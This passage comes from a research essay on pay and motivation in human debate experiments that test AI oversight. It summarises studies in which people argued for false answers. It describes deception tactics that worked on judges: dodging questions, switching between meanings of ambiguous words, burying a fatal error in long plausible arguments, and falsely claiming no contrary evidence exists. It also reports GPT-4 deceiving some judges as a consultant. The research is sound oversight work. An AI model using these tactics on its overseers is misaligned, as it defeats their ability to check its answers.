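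Payments of this size do not satisfy dominance for everyone. In one of Lupia and McCubbins's tests, participants earned money for predicting heads however the coin landed, but they predicted heads only 86% of the time. When Boudreau and McCubbins asked participants about similarly odd choices in their own sessions, some said they had been bored, had made mistakes or had wanted to see what would happen.

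Rebuttals may also do harm. Fluet and Lanzi (2021), in *Cross-Examination*, modelled parties who gather evidence, choose what to disclose and then question each other to suggest that something is missing. Cross-examination made decisions worse, partly because both parties gathered less evidence. A later version, *Adversarial disclosure with cross-examination*, found that this harm arises when the procedure lacks appropriate safeguards, such as a chance to re-examine a witness whom the other side has discredited. An honest debater likewise needs time to answer an accusation of selective quotation.

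### Advocates who persuade themselves

People who argue for a side often begin to believe it. Linda Babcock, George Loewenstein, Samuel Issacharoff and Colin Camerer demonstrated this effect in *Biased Judgments of Fairness in Bargaining* (1995). They gave 94 participants the file of a lawsuit over a collision between a motorcycle and a car. The participants, paired as plaintiff and defendant, bargained over a settlement for real money. They also guessed what a judge would award, with a bonus for accuracy.

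Some pairs learned their roles before reading the file and others only afterwards. Everyone saw the same documents, but those who read with a role in mind disagreed much more about the fair settlement (an effect of about 1.1 standard deviations) and the likely award (about 0.9). Of the pairs who knew their roles in advance, 28% failed to settle, compared with 6% of the others. Babcock and Loewenstein (1997), in *Explaining Bargaining Impasse*, attribute the bias to selective evaluation of information. Hippel and Hoeppner (2019), in *Biased judgements of fairness in bargaining*, repeated the experiment and found smaller but still substantial effects of about 0.6 and 0.4 standard deviations.

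Practised advocates can also persuade themselves. In *Self-Persuasion*, Schwardmann, Tripodi and van der Weele (2022) surveyed 473 debaters from 58 countries at four international tournaments. The organisers randomly assigned each debater to propose or oppose a motion, such as one regretting free movement within the European Union, and gave them 15 minutes to prepare. The debaters then estimated the probability that claims helpful to one side were true, for example that more than 35% of surveyed Britons thought Europe's passport-free area had more disadvantages than advantages for their country. They also estimated how likely the proposing side was to win most of the debates in other rooms. Accurate answers raised their chance of a cash prize.

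Before the debate began, the two sides' beliefs differed by 7.2 percentage points on the facts and 5.9 points on the likely winner. After an hour of argument, the gaps were 5.1 and 7.9 points. The debaters could list more of the other side's arguments than before, but they were no closer on who deserved to win. Raising the prize for accuracy from €5 to €50 made no clear difference, which suggests that the debaters really held these beliefs. The effects were only about a fifth of the average in laboratory studies.

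Paying people to persuade others can have a similar effect. *Persuasion and self persuasion* (Schwardmann and van der Weele, Imperfect Cognitions, 2020) describes a laboratory experiment in which people became more confident that they had done well on an intellectual test when they learned that they could earn money by convincing others of it. Raising people's confidence also made them more persuasive, both in what they said and in how they behaved. At the tournaments, Schwardmann and colleagues likewise found that debaters whose beliefs happened to match their assigned side received higher scores.

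In an oversight experiment, a role-player may therefore come to believe the answer they were assigned to defend. A debater who believes a false answer doesn't feel bad about lying and may argue with more conviction, but one who knows it is false can see which evidence to hide. The adviser who left out the Cubans' complaint presumably understood what it implied. An adviser who believed the false answer might have thought the complaint harmless and left it in.

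Lind and colleagues found that partisan law students hid slightly fewer unfavourable facts when they believed that their opponent was also a partisan. The researchers tentatively suggested that opposition made these students more determined to win, and that they then misread some damaging facts as helpful. Students who overestimated how much of the evidence favoured them also tended to pass on a less one-sided selection. Stronger motivation may therefore make an advocate search harder but judge the results less well.

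Self-persuasion is probably weaker in most oversight debates, because the researcher tells the dishonest debater that the assigned answer is false. Neither the lawsuit nor the tournament motions had a side that participants knew to be wrong. But a debater can know an answer is false and still overestimate how convincing the judge will find it, and so stop searching too soon. Researchers could limit this by having debaters read the story before they learn which answer to defend. They could also pay debaters for accurately predicting the judge's verdict, with a reward too small to outweigh the bonus for winning.

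### How far these settings are from AI oversight

| Setting | What the judge lacked | What advocates could say | Advocates' practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bar-fight case | Facts about the fight | A selection of facts supplied by the experimenter | First-year law students, one session |
| Maths problems | An answer that some judges could work out alone | "a" or "b", sometimes with up to three rounds of reasons | Randomly chosen participants |
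| Debating tournaments | Little, since the judges were experienced debaters and the motions had no known true answer | Speeches over about an hour | More than two years on average |
| Oversight of a highly capable AI | The ability to solve the task or check much of the work | Long arguments with evidence | Training over very large numbers of debates |

The knowledge gap matters most for the encouraging result about reasons. *Competition in the Courtroom* (Boudreau and McCubbins, 2009) reports that, in the same experiments, exchanging reasons helped students with low maths scores enough to catch up with stronger students. Even with reasons, students still made significantly worse decisions on hard problems than on easy ones, and the hard problems came from a school-level test. A judge assessing a claim in advanced physics may be unable to check any of the reasons, and would then have only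 the debaters' word for which side is right.

Longer messages could help either an honest or a dishonest debater. A lie of one letter gives an opponent nothing to refute, while a long false argument has many steps where an opponent could find an error. But length also lets a dishonest debater leave out inconvenient lines, as the partisan law students left out unfavourable facts, and hide a weak step among sound ones. The maths experiments can't show which effect is larger, because the experts' reasons were short and often chosen from a menu the researchers had written.

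The experts in those experiments also had almost no chance to practise. Boudreau and McCubbins chose new experts for each problem so that none could build a reputation, which also kept them from learning which false reasons worked. Tournament debaters have far more experience. The most experienced were about half as biased about the facts as the rest, but just as overconfident about their side's chances. Experienced debaters may resemble a knowing deceiver more closely than beginners do, because they are more skilled and see more clearly which facts are against them.

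## Oversight experiments in which people argued for false answers

Between 2019 and 2023, researchers at OpenAI and New York University ran several experiments in which people defended false answers or wrote misleading summaries. Some were looking for weaknesses in a protocol. Others earned bonuses, competed on a leaderboard or followed an instruction. None of the experiments compared people who were paid for success with people who did the same task without such pay, so the evidence about the effect of pay is indirect, such as how hard the liars seem to have worked and how often they succeeded.

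### Researchers who wanted the lies to work

At OpenAI, Barnes and colleagues had contractors and staff debate problems from the book *Thinking Physics*. One problem was whether the water level falls, rises or stays the same when a floating ice cube containing a large air bubble melts. One debater honestly defended the right answer, while the other defended a clearly worse one. The researchers wanted judges to find the right answer more than 90% of the time after reading for at most ten minutes.

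In early debates, even very capable judges who questioned the debaters and spent about an hour on a debate did not reliably reach the right answer. Dishonest debaters were good at avoiding questions. In one exchange, the honest debater asked whether the water level would still stay the same if the density of the ice varied. The dishonest debater pretended not to understand, asked what varying density meant, and added a new question to change the subject.

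Dishonest debaters also did well when they set the terms of the discussion. They could break a problem down in the wrong way and then make only true statements within that framework. The honest debater then had to spend the debate attacking the framework instead of explaining the right answer.

Ambiguous wording gave dishonest debaters another advantage. One argued that when air escapes from an iceberg, the iceberg sinks lower, its displacement increases and water spills over the edge of the tub. If "the iceberg" means only the ice, its displacement does increase, but that doesn't make the water spill over. If it means the ice and the air together, the displacement doesn't change. The dishonest debater could switch to whichever meaning suited the latest objection, and the honest debater had only a few hundred characters to explain the trick.

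Barnes and colleagues changed the rules to deal with these tactics. Each new round focused on a single disputed claim, so the judge had to decide only a narrow point. Debaters could also cross-examine an earlier version of their opponent, one who did not know how the debate had gone since. An AI system can be copied to do this, but people can only imitate it, for instance by replaying the debate when an answer has changed. This depends on good faith, because a debater who expects to lose could keep demanding replays, and a large bonus for winning would have given debaters a reason to do so. Real stakes can therefore make a protocol work less well when people can only imitate it, even if an AI system could follow it properly.

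*Debate update*, by Barnes and Christiano, describes a dishonest strategy that still worked under the new rules. The dishonest debater supports the false answer with a long chain of plausible claims that contains a fatal error. Neither debater knows where the error is, so the honest one can only say that something must be wrong. To the judge, this looks much like a sound but complicated argument facing a vague objection. As far as Barnes and Christiano could tell, such an argument could be built for every physics problem they had studied. They had no remedy, and thought that theory or experiments with AI systems would now be more useful than further human debates.

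Barnes and colleagues describe no payment for winning. They planned to offer a bounty, along with harder questions and attacks by outsiders, but only after the debates had become reliable, which seems never to have happened. The dishonest side was still strong. The project aimed to find out where debate fails, so a successful lie was a useful result and the people arguing for false answers had good reason to do their best.

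The lack of a bounty matters less here than it would if the protocol had succeeded. In that case, better-motivated liars might still have fooled the judges. But a false argument that a well-informed opponent can't refute reveals a real weakness even if unpaid people found it, and a bounty could only have exposed that weakness sooner. Barnes and Christiano give examples rather than a success rate, however, so their work shows that debaters can construct such arguments but not how often judges would believe them.

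### Freelance writers with a bonus for each judge

Parrish and colleagues relied on money instead. They received 112 applications through the freelancing site Upwork, put 24 writers through a paid trial and kept the 14 who did best. Each writer read stories of about 5,000 words and, for about 14 questions per story, argued for one of two answers. Arguments could be up to 500 characters long and came with one to three short quotations.

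About half of the assigned answers were false, but writers didn't learn which ones until they received feedback from the judging. Someone who has read the whole story can often tell, but some writers may have believed the false answer they were defending. The higher bonus for false answers could therefore influence writers only through their own guesses about whether an answer was false. A writer who was 90% sure that an answer was false could expect 46 cents from each judge who chose it (0.9 × $0.50 + 0.1 × $0.10), while a writer who had no idea could expect 30 cents.

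One question asked what showed that Si, a space pilot, was humble. The right answer was that he didn't realise people in a fashionable bar would treat him as a celebrity. The false answer was his behaviour at a banquet where he received a gold watch, and the writer arguing for it used three genuine quotations about his indifference to luxury and gold watches. The quotations show that Si has modest wants, which a hurried reader could easily mistake for humility.

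The judges were 194 online workers, who had 90 seconds with the full story and could search it. Each worker judged some questions with the story alone, some with the writers' quotations as well, and some with both the quotations and the arguments, but never judged the same question twice. On about half of the questions, the false answer had tempted both hurried and careful readers in earlier tests. On these, judges were right 68.0% of the time with the story alone and 73.3% with the quotations. Adding the arguments brought no further improvement, with judges right 71.7% of the time.

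One possible reason is that no writer had to answer an opponent. Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022), in *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions*, therefore hired a new group of professional writers to attack the existing arguments. In one story, passengers are trapped on an alien ship, and the false answer was that the ship wanted to deliver them unharmed to bounty hunters. The original writer for the true answer had already pointed out that the story never mentions bounty hunters. The new writer for the false answer called that argument "deceptive" for ignoring the ship's hostile intentions, and said its masters were "likely bounty hunters from context clues".

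Judges now had up to five minutes for each judgement and could abstain. Abstaining paid best only for judges who were less than about 60% sure of an answer in one set of sessions, and less than about 75% sure in another. The table shows their verdicts after the counter-arguments.

| What judges saw besides the story | Incentive to abstain | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quotations | Weak | 74.8% | 17.5% | 7.7% |
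| Quotations and arguments | Weak | 72.2% | 20.7% | 7.1% |
| Quotations | Strong | 66.7% | 13.7% | 19.6% |
| Quotations and arguments | Strong | 64.7% | 13.3% | 22.0% |

Arguments again did not help the judges. With a weak incentive to abstain, judges who read them were wrong slightly more often, but the difference was not statistically significant.

### What one more deceived judge was worth

The follow-up raised the writers' bonus to $0.20 for each judge they persuaded of a true answer and $0.75 for each judge they persuaded of a false one. The writer with the false answer also received $0.75 when a judge abstained, so making a judge unsure earned as much as persuading one. But only three judges determined the bonus for each question, instead of five.

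| | First experiment | Follow-up |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed pay per story | $18.00 | $18.00 |
| Average bonus per story | $7.43 | $7.20 |
| Bonus as a share of average pay | 29% | 29% |
| Extra pay for deceiving one more judge | $0.50 | $0.75 |
| The same, as a share of average pay per story | 2.0% | 3.0% |
| Most that one false argument could earn | $2.50 | $2.25 |

In the second experiment, the bonus for each persuaded judge was larger, but persuading every judge of a false answer earned slightly less than before, and the average bonus hardly changed. The experiment therefore did not test higher stakes.

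The 29% bonus overstates the reward for lying well, because a writer of ordinary skill received most of it without special effort. If half of the answers in the first experiment were false, the average bonus of $7.43 implies that judges chose the false answer about 27% of the time. A much more persuasive writer who fooled 37% of judges would have earned about $1.78 more per story, a rise of 7%.

The reward for spending longer on a single argument was smaller still. If ten more minutes of searching had raised each of five judges' chances of choosing a false answer by 10 percentage points, the writer would have gained an expected 25 cents. Parrish and colleagues estimated that a story took about an hour, so the writer would have earned about $4.24, before Upwork's fees, by spending those ten minutes on the next story. Because writers were paid a fixed amount per story, they had a reason to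 finish quickly, and the bonus was far too small to offset this.

The bonus met the salience condition for inducing a value, but probably not the dominance condition. Writers had other reasons to work carefully. They had competed for the job, they could see how many judges each of their arguments had persuaded, and the work continued over several rounds. These motives may have mattered more than the money. If so, these experiments differ less from unpaid ones than one would expect from their payment rules.

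Another weakness of the follow-up was that its bonuses depended on judgements that pilot judges made after looking through the story for up to five minutes. Writers couldn't control what the judges found there, so extra effort on an argument would have had less influence on the verdict, and a bonus of any size would have been a weaker incentive.

### University debaters on a leaderboard

Michael and colleagues chose skilled debaters and offered them no bonus. According to *Empirical Progress on Debate*, a talk about the project, they hired half of New York University's debate team. The 12 team members had at least a year of competitive experience. The other participants were six members of the research team and a master's student who had spent six years studying Jewish legal reasoning. All 19 both debated and judged.

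The six researchers had a professional interest in whether debate worked. This could have led them to argue less forcefully for false answers, or more forcefully if they wanted a convincing test. Participants did not see who else was in a debate until they had filled in a feedback form afterwards, so going easy on a particular colleague would have been difficult.

Judges, honest debaters and dishonest debaters had separate leaderboards. A debater's score was the base-2 logarithm of the judge's final probability for the debater's answer, so the score was 0 if the judge was certain of that answer and −1 if the judge gave it 50%. Moving a judge from 1% to 10% was worth 3.3 points, but moving a judge from 50% to 99% was worth only 1 point. To get a high average, a dishonest debater therefore needed above all to avoid very low final probabilities.

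This scoring rule gave losing debaters a good reason to keep trying, but it was less suited to producing successful lies. Judge accuracy depends only on which answer the judge prefers, and raising a judge's confidence in a debater's answer from 40% to 60%, which reverses the verdict, earned only 0.6 points. A cash bonus for each deceived judge would have rewarded that reversal directly but paid nothing for raising a judge's confidence from 1% to 10%.

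Judges were right in 84% of the 154 debates and 74% of the 96 consultancies. The difference was statistically significant (p = 0.04) and barely remained so after adjusting for differences between judges (p = 0.0487). A rough 95% interval for the difference runs from about zero to 21 percentage points. If dishonest debaters had won one more debate, the unadjusted p-value would have been about 0.06.

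Dishonest human consultants deceived their judges 40% of the time. Only about 50 sessions had a dishonest consultant, so the underlying rate could plausibly be from a quarter to a little over half. The AI model GPT-4, in the same role, deceived judges in only 13% of its sessions. Its developers had trained it to be helpful and honest, which may explain part of the gap. The human consultants fooled attentive judges fairly often without being offered a bonus, so they must have made some effort to persuade them.

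They had also received coaching in regular feedback sessions, where participants discussed what had gone wrong in earlier sessions. One piece of advice was that a dishonest consultant whose judge asked for evidence on the other side could say the story contained none, or could appear cooperative, especially if the judge was becoming suspicious. Consultancy began in June 2023, four months after data collection started, so many consultants had probably practiced arguing about these stories for months.

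Some participants evidently wanted badly to win. In at least one debate, the person defending the true answer decided that lying would help.

### What the mistakes reveal about each side

Michael and colleagues looked for the causes of every wrong verdict, and a verdict could have several. Their percentages correspond to 24 debates and 25 consultancies. The table lists the most common causes.

| Cause of the wrong verdict | Debates | Consultancies |
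|---|---|---|
| Honest side didn't present important evidence | 46% | 20% |
| Judge overlooked a clear argument from the honest side | 38% | 20% |
| Dishonest side played on a judge's false intuition | 29% | 24% |
| Judge stopped after a single round | 25% | 8% |
| Honest side didn't respond to the opponent | 21% | 0% |
| Judge couldn't get key evidence from a dishonest consultant | – | 52% |

In debates, most of these causes were failures by the honest side or the judge. But this count can't show how often the dishonest side played badly, because the researchers examined only the sessions in which the judge was wrong. A dishonest debater who missed an opportunity would usually have lost, so the mistake would be in one of the 130 debates that nobody analysed in this way. The count therefore doesn't establish that dishonest debaters won mainly through other people's mistakes, or that debate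 will improve as participants get better.

The debate about Pashkov, the Russian agent who sold arms to two Cubans, seems to contain such a mistake. Before the final round, the judge asked the dishonest debater for a longer quotation from Pashkov's meeting with the Cubans. The debater supplied as much as the rules allowed, including the sentence in which Pashkov slips the Cubans' invoice into his pocket. This supported the honest side, which had just quoted a passage about Pashkov leaving the invoice in a stolen car. The dishonest debater did not respond to that passage, and the judge remarked that the debater "hasn't contested any of it".

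A more determined liar might have quoted a different part of the meeting, or argued that Pashkov framed the Cubans only after deciding to use them against the Americans. The debater may not have thought of either, may have run out of space, or may have lost interest. Of these explanations, only lost interest has much to do with stakes.

Michael and colleagues warn that dishonest debaters might miss strong strategies or give up too easily, which applies to cases like this one. They think finding such strategies would require putting much more pressure on debaters to win, which may become practical only with AI systems that can debate well. A cash bonus would help a little, mainly because it could keep people from giving up.

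### Why the contrast between paid and unpaid studies says little about pay

Arguments didn't help judges in the experiments with bonuses, but debate worked better than consultancy in the experiment without them. Bonuses may make people better at arguing for false answers, and debate may have succeeded because no bonuses were offered. The results would fit that explanation, but the experiments also differed in many other ways.

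| | First bonus experiment | Follow-up with bonuses | Leaderboard experiment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay for deceiving a judge | $0.50 | $0.75 | None |
| What judges could read of the story | All of it | All of it | Only what debaters quoted |
| Judge's time | 90 seconds | Up to 5 minutes per judgement | No limit |
| Replies to the other side | None | One | As many as the judge wanted |
| Questions from the judge | No | No | Yes |
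| People arguing | Freelance writers | Freelance writers | Mostly competitive debaters |
| Feedback | Number of judges won | Number of judges won | Right answer after each session, and group reviews |
| Comparison condition | Quotations without arguments | Quotations without arguments | Consultancy |

The difference in the last row is enough to prevent a direct comparison. Parrish and colleagues compared arguments from both sides with no arguments, while Michael and colleagues compared them with arguments from one side. Arguments from both sides could easily be no better than none and still be better than arguments from one side, since a lone dishonest adviser can do real harm.

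Access to the story is probably the most important of the other differences. A judge who can search the text may reach a reasonable answer without the debaters, and so has little reason to rely on them. Nearly a quarter of the judges who answered a survey after the first bonus experiment said they mistrusted the arguments and had ignored them for at least part of the work. In Michael and colleagues' experiment, judges who had read none of the story started close to 50%, so the debaters could teach them much more. Even a very persuasive paid liar would have had limited influence on a judge who skimmed the story instead of reading the argument.

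Time limits seem less important. In a pilot for the first bonus experiment, Parrish and colleagues varied the limit between 60 and 120 seconds and found little difference in accuracy. In the follow-up, allowing five minutes made no clear difference to the value of arguments either. The follow-up also found that a single reply was not enough. However, its writers were replying to someone else's arguments, and nobody had to defend a claim under further questioning. A debater who expects another round has to consider what the opponent might quote next.

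Michael and colleagues suggest three explanations for their better results: judges could continue the debate for as long as they wished, could ask questions, and could not see the story. In a 2026 review of the field, Carro and colleagues also emphasise the length of the debates and who had access to the information. They add that when debaters and judges have the same information, debate has not consistently beaten judges who answer alone. Like Michael and colleagues, they do not mention pay.

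The payment rules make pay an unlikely explanation. In Parrish and colleagues' experiments, the bonus for a false answer was several times the bonus for a true one. If bonuses had produced much better liars, the arguments should have lowered accuracy noticeably, but in the follow-up it fell by at most two or three percentage points, and the change was not significant. More plausibly, the arguments on both sides had little influence. Pay may still matter, because the bonuses were small and judges had another source of information. These experiments therefore can't be used to estimate how Michael and colleagues' 84% would have changed if their dishonest debaters had earned money for each deceived judge.

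### Signs of effort on the dishonest side

Four of the researchers on Parrish and colleagues' follow-up used a 1-to-10 scale to rate the arguments and counter-arguments for four randomly chosen stories, with two people rating each argument. They gave high marks when they couldn't think of a more convincing argument for the same answer, so a false argument didn't lose marks just because the story contradicted it.

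| | True answer | False answer |
|---|---|---|
| Original arguments | 7.5 | 7.2 |
| Counter-arguments | 7.9 | 7.1 |

The writers evidently didn't put less effort into arguing for false answers, and reluctance to mislead doesn't seem to have held them back much. The gap in ratings was small compared with the typical disagreement between two raters, which was between 1.3 and 1.8 points. In the first experiment, arguments for false answers were about as long as arguments for true ones. In the follow-up, 85% of the counter-arguments for false answers clearly responded to the argument they were attacking, compared with 90% for true answers.

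It isn't possible to tell from the ratings how much of this effort came from the bonus, because no unpaid writers did the same task. The ratings also depend on the raters' own ability to deceive, since a researcher who can't think of a better lie will rate a weak one highly. The average of 7.2 means that the raters often could think of a better lie, even though the writers had a financial reason to find it.

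The raters also noticed that false answers were much easier to defend on some questions than on others. When one answer was plainly wrong, writers had to take facts out of context or invent them. On questions of interpretation, such as the mood of a story, the two sides were more evenly matched. Effort would probably matter most when the answer was plainly wrong, because misleading quotations are hard to find for such answers. On questions of interpretation, a writer could make a respectable case for the false answer without much searching and perhaps without feeling dishonest.

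In the leaderboard experiment, the evidence comes from an interface rule. After the opening statements, debaters wrote in turn, but the researchers hid both speeches from judges until both were ready, because dishonest debaters often took longer and the delay could have given them away. These university debaters often did the opposite of the ordinary debater in the invented example of effort, who had no bonus and spent less time on a false answer than on a true one.

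The extra time dishonest debaters took suggests that they took the role seriously, but their task may also have been harder, since the honest debater can often quote the decisive passage at once. People can also work slowly without trying harder. If participants were paid by the hour for debating, as they were for judging, they lost no money by working slowly, whereas a freelancer paid a fixed amount per story did. Michael and colleagues don't report how much longer the dishonest speeches took or what the debaters did in that time.

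Use of evidence is a better indicator of effort. Human consultants quoted 402 of the 500 characters they were allowed in each round, while GPT-4 quoted 169. People also hardly ever repeated a quotation, whereas about a quarter of what GPT-4 quoted as a consultant was repeated. Finding new passages each round takes work, but these figures combine honest and dishonest consultants, so they don't show whether the dishonest ones searched less.

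The evidence suggests that skilled or carefully selected people put real effort into arguing for false answers, whether their reward was a small bonus or a place on a leaderboard. The evidence on whether they worked as hard as they could is much weaker.

### Flaws hidden in summaries

People can also mislead a supervisor without defending a false answer. Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022), in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, asked people to summarise one aspect of a text, such as a story's setting. The same person wrote an honest summary and one with a deliberate, hard-to-detect flaw, and also described the flaw. Saunders and colleagues say they instructed people to do this and mention no bonus for flaws that went unnoticed.

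Other participants, who had not seen the text before, then listed as many faults in each summary as they could. They had no time limit but were told to read only as much of the text as they needed. They found the planted flaw 27% of the time without help and 45% of the time when an AI model suggested possible faults. Each figure has a standard error of about five percentage points.

Unaided readers therefore missed nearly three-quarters of the planted flaws. An instruction can evidently be enough to produce effective deception when the task is to hide one error in an otherwise accurate text. This is easier than debating because the writer chooses where to put the error, can surround it with true statements, and never has to answer questions about it. A debater has to defend whichever false answer the researcher assigns, often against an opponent who knows the story just as well.

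The result also depends on how writers interpreted the instruction. A flaw is easiest to hide when it is unimportant, so a writer who wanted to finish quickly could comply by slightly misstating a minor detail. A high rate of missed flaws may then reflect low effort rather than skill. Paying a bonus for every undetected flaw would make this worse by rewarding the most trivial errors. To learn whether people can hide errors that matter, researchers would have to pay for flaws that are both serious and undetected.

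## What human judges are paid for

The readers who missed most of the planted flaws in those summaries were acting as judges, and judges can be careless too. When a liar makes little effort, a protocol looks safer than it is because the judge sees through the poor case. Careless judging has the opposite effect, because the judge accepts some false answers that a careful reader would have caught. Both problems can occur in the same experiment, and judge accuracy alone doesn't show which is larger.

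Judges also need a different level of motivation from the people defending false answers. Researchers want those people to try as hard as possible, but a judge stands in for a human supervisor, who may well be someone reading transcripts for a wage. If real supervisors will skim, judges who skim give a more realistic estimate of how well a protocol will work. Well-motivated judges show what the protocol could achieve with careful supervisors.

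### What carelessness costs

Suppose a fifth of the judges guess instead of reading. If careful judges would reach 90% accuracy, the average falls to 82% (0.8 × 90% + 0.2 × 50%). If they would reach 75%, it falls to 70%. Guessing lowers accuracy under every protocol, and lowers it most under the protocols that work best.

Most careless judges read quickly and miss something rather than guess. This could do more harm in a debate than in a consultancy, because a debate judge has two cases to compare. At first sight, the evidence supports this. In Michael and colleagues' experiment, judges overlooked a clear argument in 38% of the debates they got wrong, but in only 20% of the consultancies they got wrong. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) had AI models argue about the same kind of science-fiction stories before human judges.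 Inattention contributed to 25% of the wrong verdicts in debates and 11% in consultancies.

These percentages are misleading because judges made fewer mistakes of other kinds in debates. Across all sessions, inattention contributed to a wrong verdict in about 5.8% of Michael and colleagues' debates and 5.2% of their consultancies. It did so in about 3.0% of Khan and colleagues' debates and 2.4% of their consultancies. Debate judges were therefore hardly more likely to make a mistake through inattention. They also had no more to read, since Michael and colleagues' debates were about two-thirds as long as their consultancies, and Khan and colleagues limited both kinds of transcript to 900 words. Longer transcripts may still make carelessness more harmful, but neither experiment tested this.

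By the same figures, if better motivation had eliminated all inattention, accuracy in debates could have risen from 84% to at most about 90% in Michael and colleagues' experiment, and from 88% to at most about 91% in Khan and colleagues'.

### A score for honest probabilities

Michael and colleagues asked judges how likely each answer was to be true, and scored them with this formula:

S = log₂(p) − 0.05t

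Here p is the judge's final probability for the true answer, and t is the number of times the judge chose to continue the session. Apart from the penalty for extra rounds, this is the debaters' scoring rule applied to the true answer. A judge who assigns the true answer a probability of 1% scores −6.6 before the penalty.

A judge who wants a high average score does best by reporting what they really believe. Let q be the probability that a judge privately gives to answer A, and r the probability they report. Leaving out the penalty, they expect to score:

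q·log₂(r) + (1 − q)·log₂(1 − r)

The slope of this expression with respect to r is q/r − (1 − q)/(1 − r), multiplied by a positive constant. It is zero when q(1 − r) = r(1 − q), which simplifies to r = q. The slope is positive when r is below q and negative when above, so the honest report gives the highest expected score. Statisticians call a formula with this property a *proper scoring rule*.

For example, a judge who is 80% sure expects a score of −0.72 from reporting 80%. Reporting 99% lowers the expected score to −1.34, because the large loss when the judge is wrong outweighs the small gain when the judge is right. Reporting 50%, which always scores −1, would be better than reporting 99%.

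The 0.05 penalty per round gives judges a reason to finish. Without it, a session could continue until the debaters had quoted the whole story, and the judge would no longer depend on them. An extra round that moves a judge from 80% to 90% on the true answer adds log₂(0.9) − log₂(0.8), or 0.17, to the judge's score, which offsets the penalty for about three rounds.

However, a judge deciding whether to continue doesn't know which answer the next round will favour. Suppose a judge at 80% expects to be equally likely to end up at 90% or 70%. Another round would then raise their expected score from −0.722 to −0.675. This gain of 0.047 is slightly smaller than the penalty for the round, so the judge should stop. If the two possibilities were 95% and 65%, the gain would be 0.11 and the round would be worthwhile. At 80%, a judge trying to maximise their score should continue only if the next round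 is likely to shift their estimate by more than about ten percentage points.

### Hourly pay and early verdicts

The score affected only a judge's leaderboard rank, not the hourly wage, so the proof that honesty is the best strategy holds only for judges who cared about their rank or wanted to follow the researchers' request.

Judges did not consistently maximise their scores. An average round of human debate gave the judge 0.09 bits of information (the unit of the score), more than the 0.05-bit penalty for each round. An average round with a human consultant gave only 0.01 bits. A judge who cared only about the score would usually have ended consultancies quickly, but they lasted 4.0 rounds on average, compared with 2.7 for debates. Judges averaged −1.24 in these consultancies, lower than the −1 they would have scored by reporting 50% at the start and leaving.

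The judges may have carried on for extra rounds because they cared more about finding the right answer than about their rank, and kept hoping the consultant would reveal something decisive. They were also paid by the hour, so extra rounds cost them no money. Judges who carry on for either reason are probably more patient than busy supervisors would be.

In debates, some judges made the opposite mistake and stopped too early. In 25% of the debates that judges got wrong, they had stopped after one round, before either side could answer the other's opening statement. In another 8%, they had changed their minds and ended the debate immediately, so nobody could respond to their new reasoning. Michael and colleagues suggest requiring an extra round in these situations or giving judges a larger incentive to be correct.

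The effect of a larger incentive would depend on how the researchers paid it. A bonus proportional to the whole score would scale the reward for accuracy and the penalty for extra rounds equally. It could keep a bored judge reading, but a judge who was already maximising the score would stop at the same point. To change that point, researchers would have to raise the reward for accuracy relative to the penalty, for example by halving the penalty to 0.025.

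Overconfidence is harder to fix with money. When judges of human debates were at least 95% confident, they were right only 88% of the time. A judge who sincerely reports 95% confidence expects to gain at most 0.29 from learning the truth. If that judge is right only 88% of the time, the average gain is 0.58, twice as much. The judge will therefore stop too early, even while trying to maximise the score. Feedback should help more than pay, and Michael and colleagues showed judges the correct answer after every session so that they could adjust.

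### Bonuses for correct verdicts

Parrish and colleagues tied judges' pay to accuracy. In their first experiment, which had a 90-second limit, online workers earned $0.15 for each judgement and another $0.40 if it was correct. A judge who guessed could expect $0.35 per question, while one who was right 73.3% of the time, the accuracy that judges reached with the writers' quotations, could expect $0.44. Careful reading was therefore worth about nine cents per question, and a worker who could move straight on to another question might have earned more per minute by guessing. A correct judge earned the same bonus whether they were 55% or 95% sure, so the bonus gave judges no reason to show how confident they were.

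In their follow-up, Parrish and colleagues had judges use a seven-position slider, with abstaining in the middle and three levels of confidence on each side. At first, the payments gave judges only a weak incentive to abstain. The researchers changed the amounts after finding that judges were more confident than expected.

| Judge's choice | Weak incentive to abstain: right / wrong | Strong incentive to abstain: right / wrong |
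|---|---|---|
| Abstain | $0.15 in either case | $0.20 in either case |
| Slightly confident | +$0.30 / −$0.05 | +$0.35 / −$0.17 |
| Moderately confident | +$0.45 / −$0.30 | +$0.40 / −$0.33 |
| Completely confident | +$0.60 / −$0.60 | +$0.45 / −$0.55 |

Under the weak incentive, a judge who thinks an answer has probability q of being right expects to earn 0.30q − 0.05(1 − q) dollars by choosing it with slight confidence. This is more than the $0.15 that abstaining pays when q is above 57%. Under the strong incentive, the same calculation gives a threshold of 71%. Parrish and colleagues' thresholds of 60% and 75% are slightly higher because they worked in steps of five percentage points.

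These payments reveal less about a judge's beliefs than Michael and colleagues' score does. Under the weak incentive, any judge who is more than 67% sure can expect to earn the most by choosing complete confidence, so judges who are 70% sure and 99% sure should give the same response. However, the payments are easier to understand, and judges could keep the money.

After the incentive changed, judges who read the arguments abstained about three times as often as before, and judges who saw only quotations abstained about two and a half times as often. Accuracy on the questions they answered rose from about 78% to 83% with arguments and from 81% to 83% with quotations alone, but the effect of the incentive was not statistically significant.

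Among judges who saw arguments, the shares of right and wrong verdicts each fell by about 7.5 percentage points as abstentions rose. If the questions were equally hard in both sets of sessions, the verdicts these judges gave up were no better than guesses, and they lost nothing by abstaining. On the same assumption, about two-thirds of the verdicts given up by judges who saw only quotations would have been right.

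The money may not have caused these changes. Some judges had said in a survey that they disliked appearing indecisive, or thought the aim was to pick the answer that sounded more correct. When Parrish and colleagues changed the payments, they also told judges that abstaining was far better than answering wrongly, and that nobody would lose their place for abstaining often. That message alone could have had much of the effect, since it removed two reasons for answering that had nothing to do with money.

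### Human judges of AI debaters

Several experiments since 2024 have used AI models as debaters and hired people only to judge. Khan and colleagues paid their judges $35 an hour throughout. They started with 30 people and kept the 21 who agreed most with the others' verdicts and wrote the best explanations. Judges had to explain every verdict, which makes guessing more work than reading the debate.

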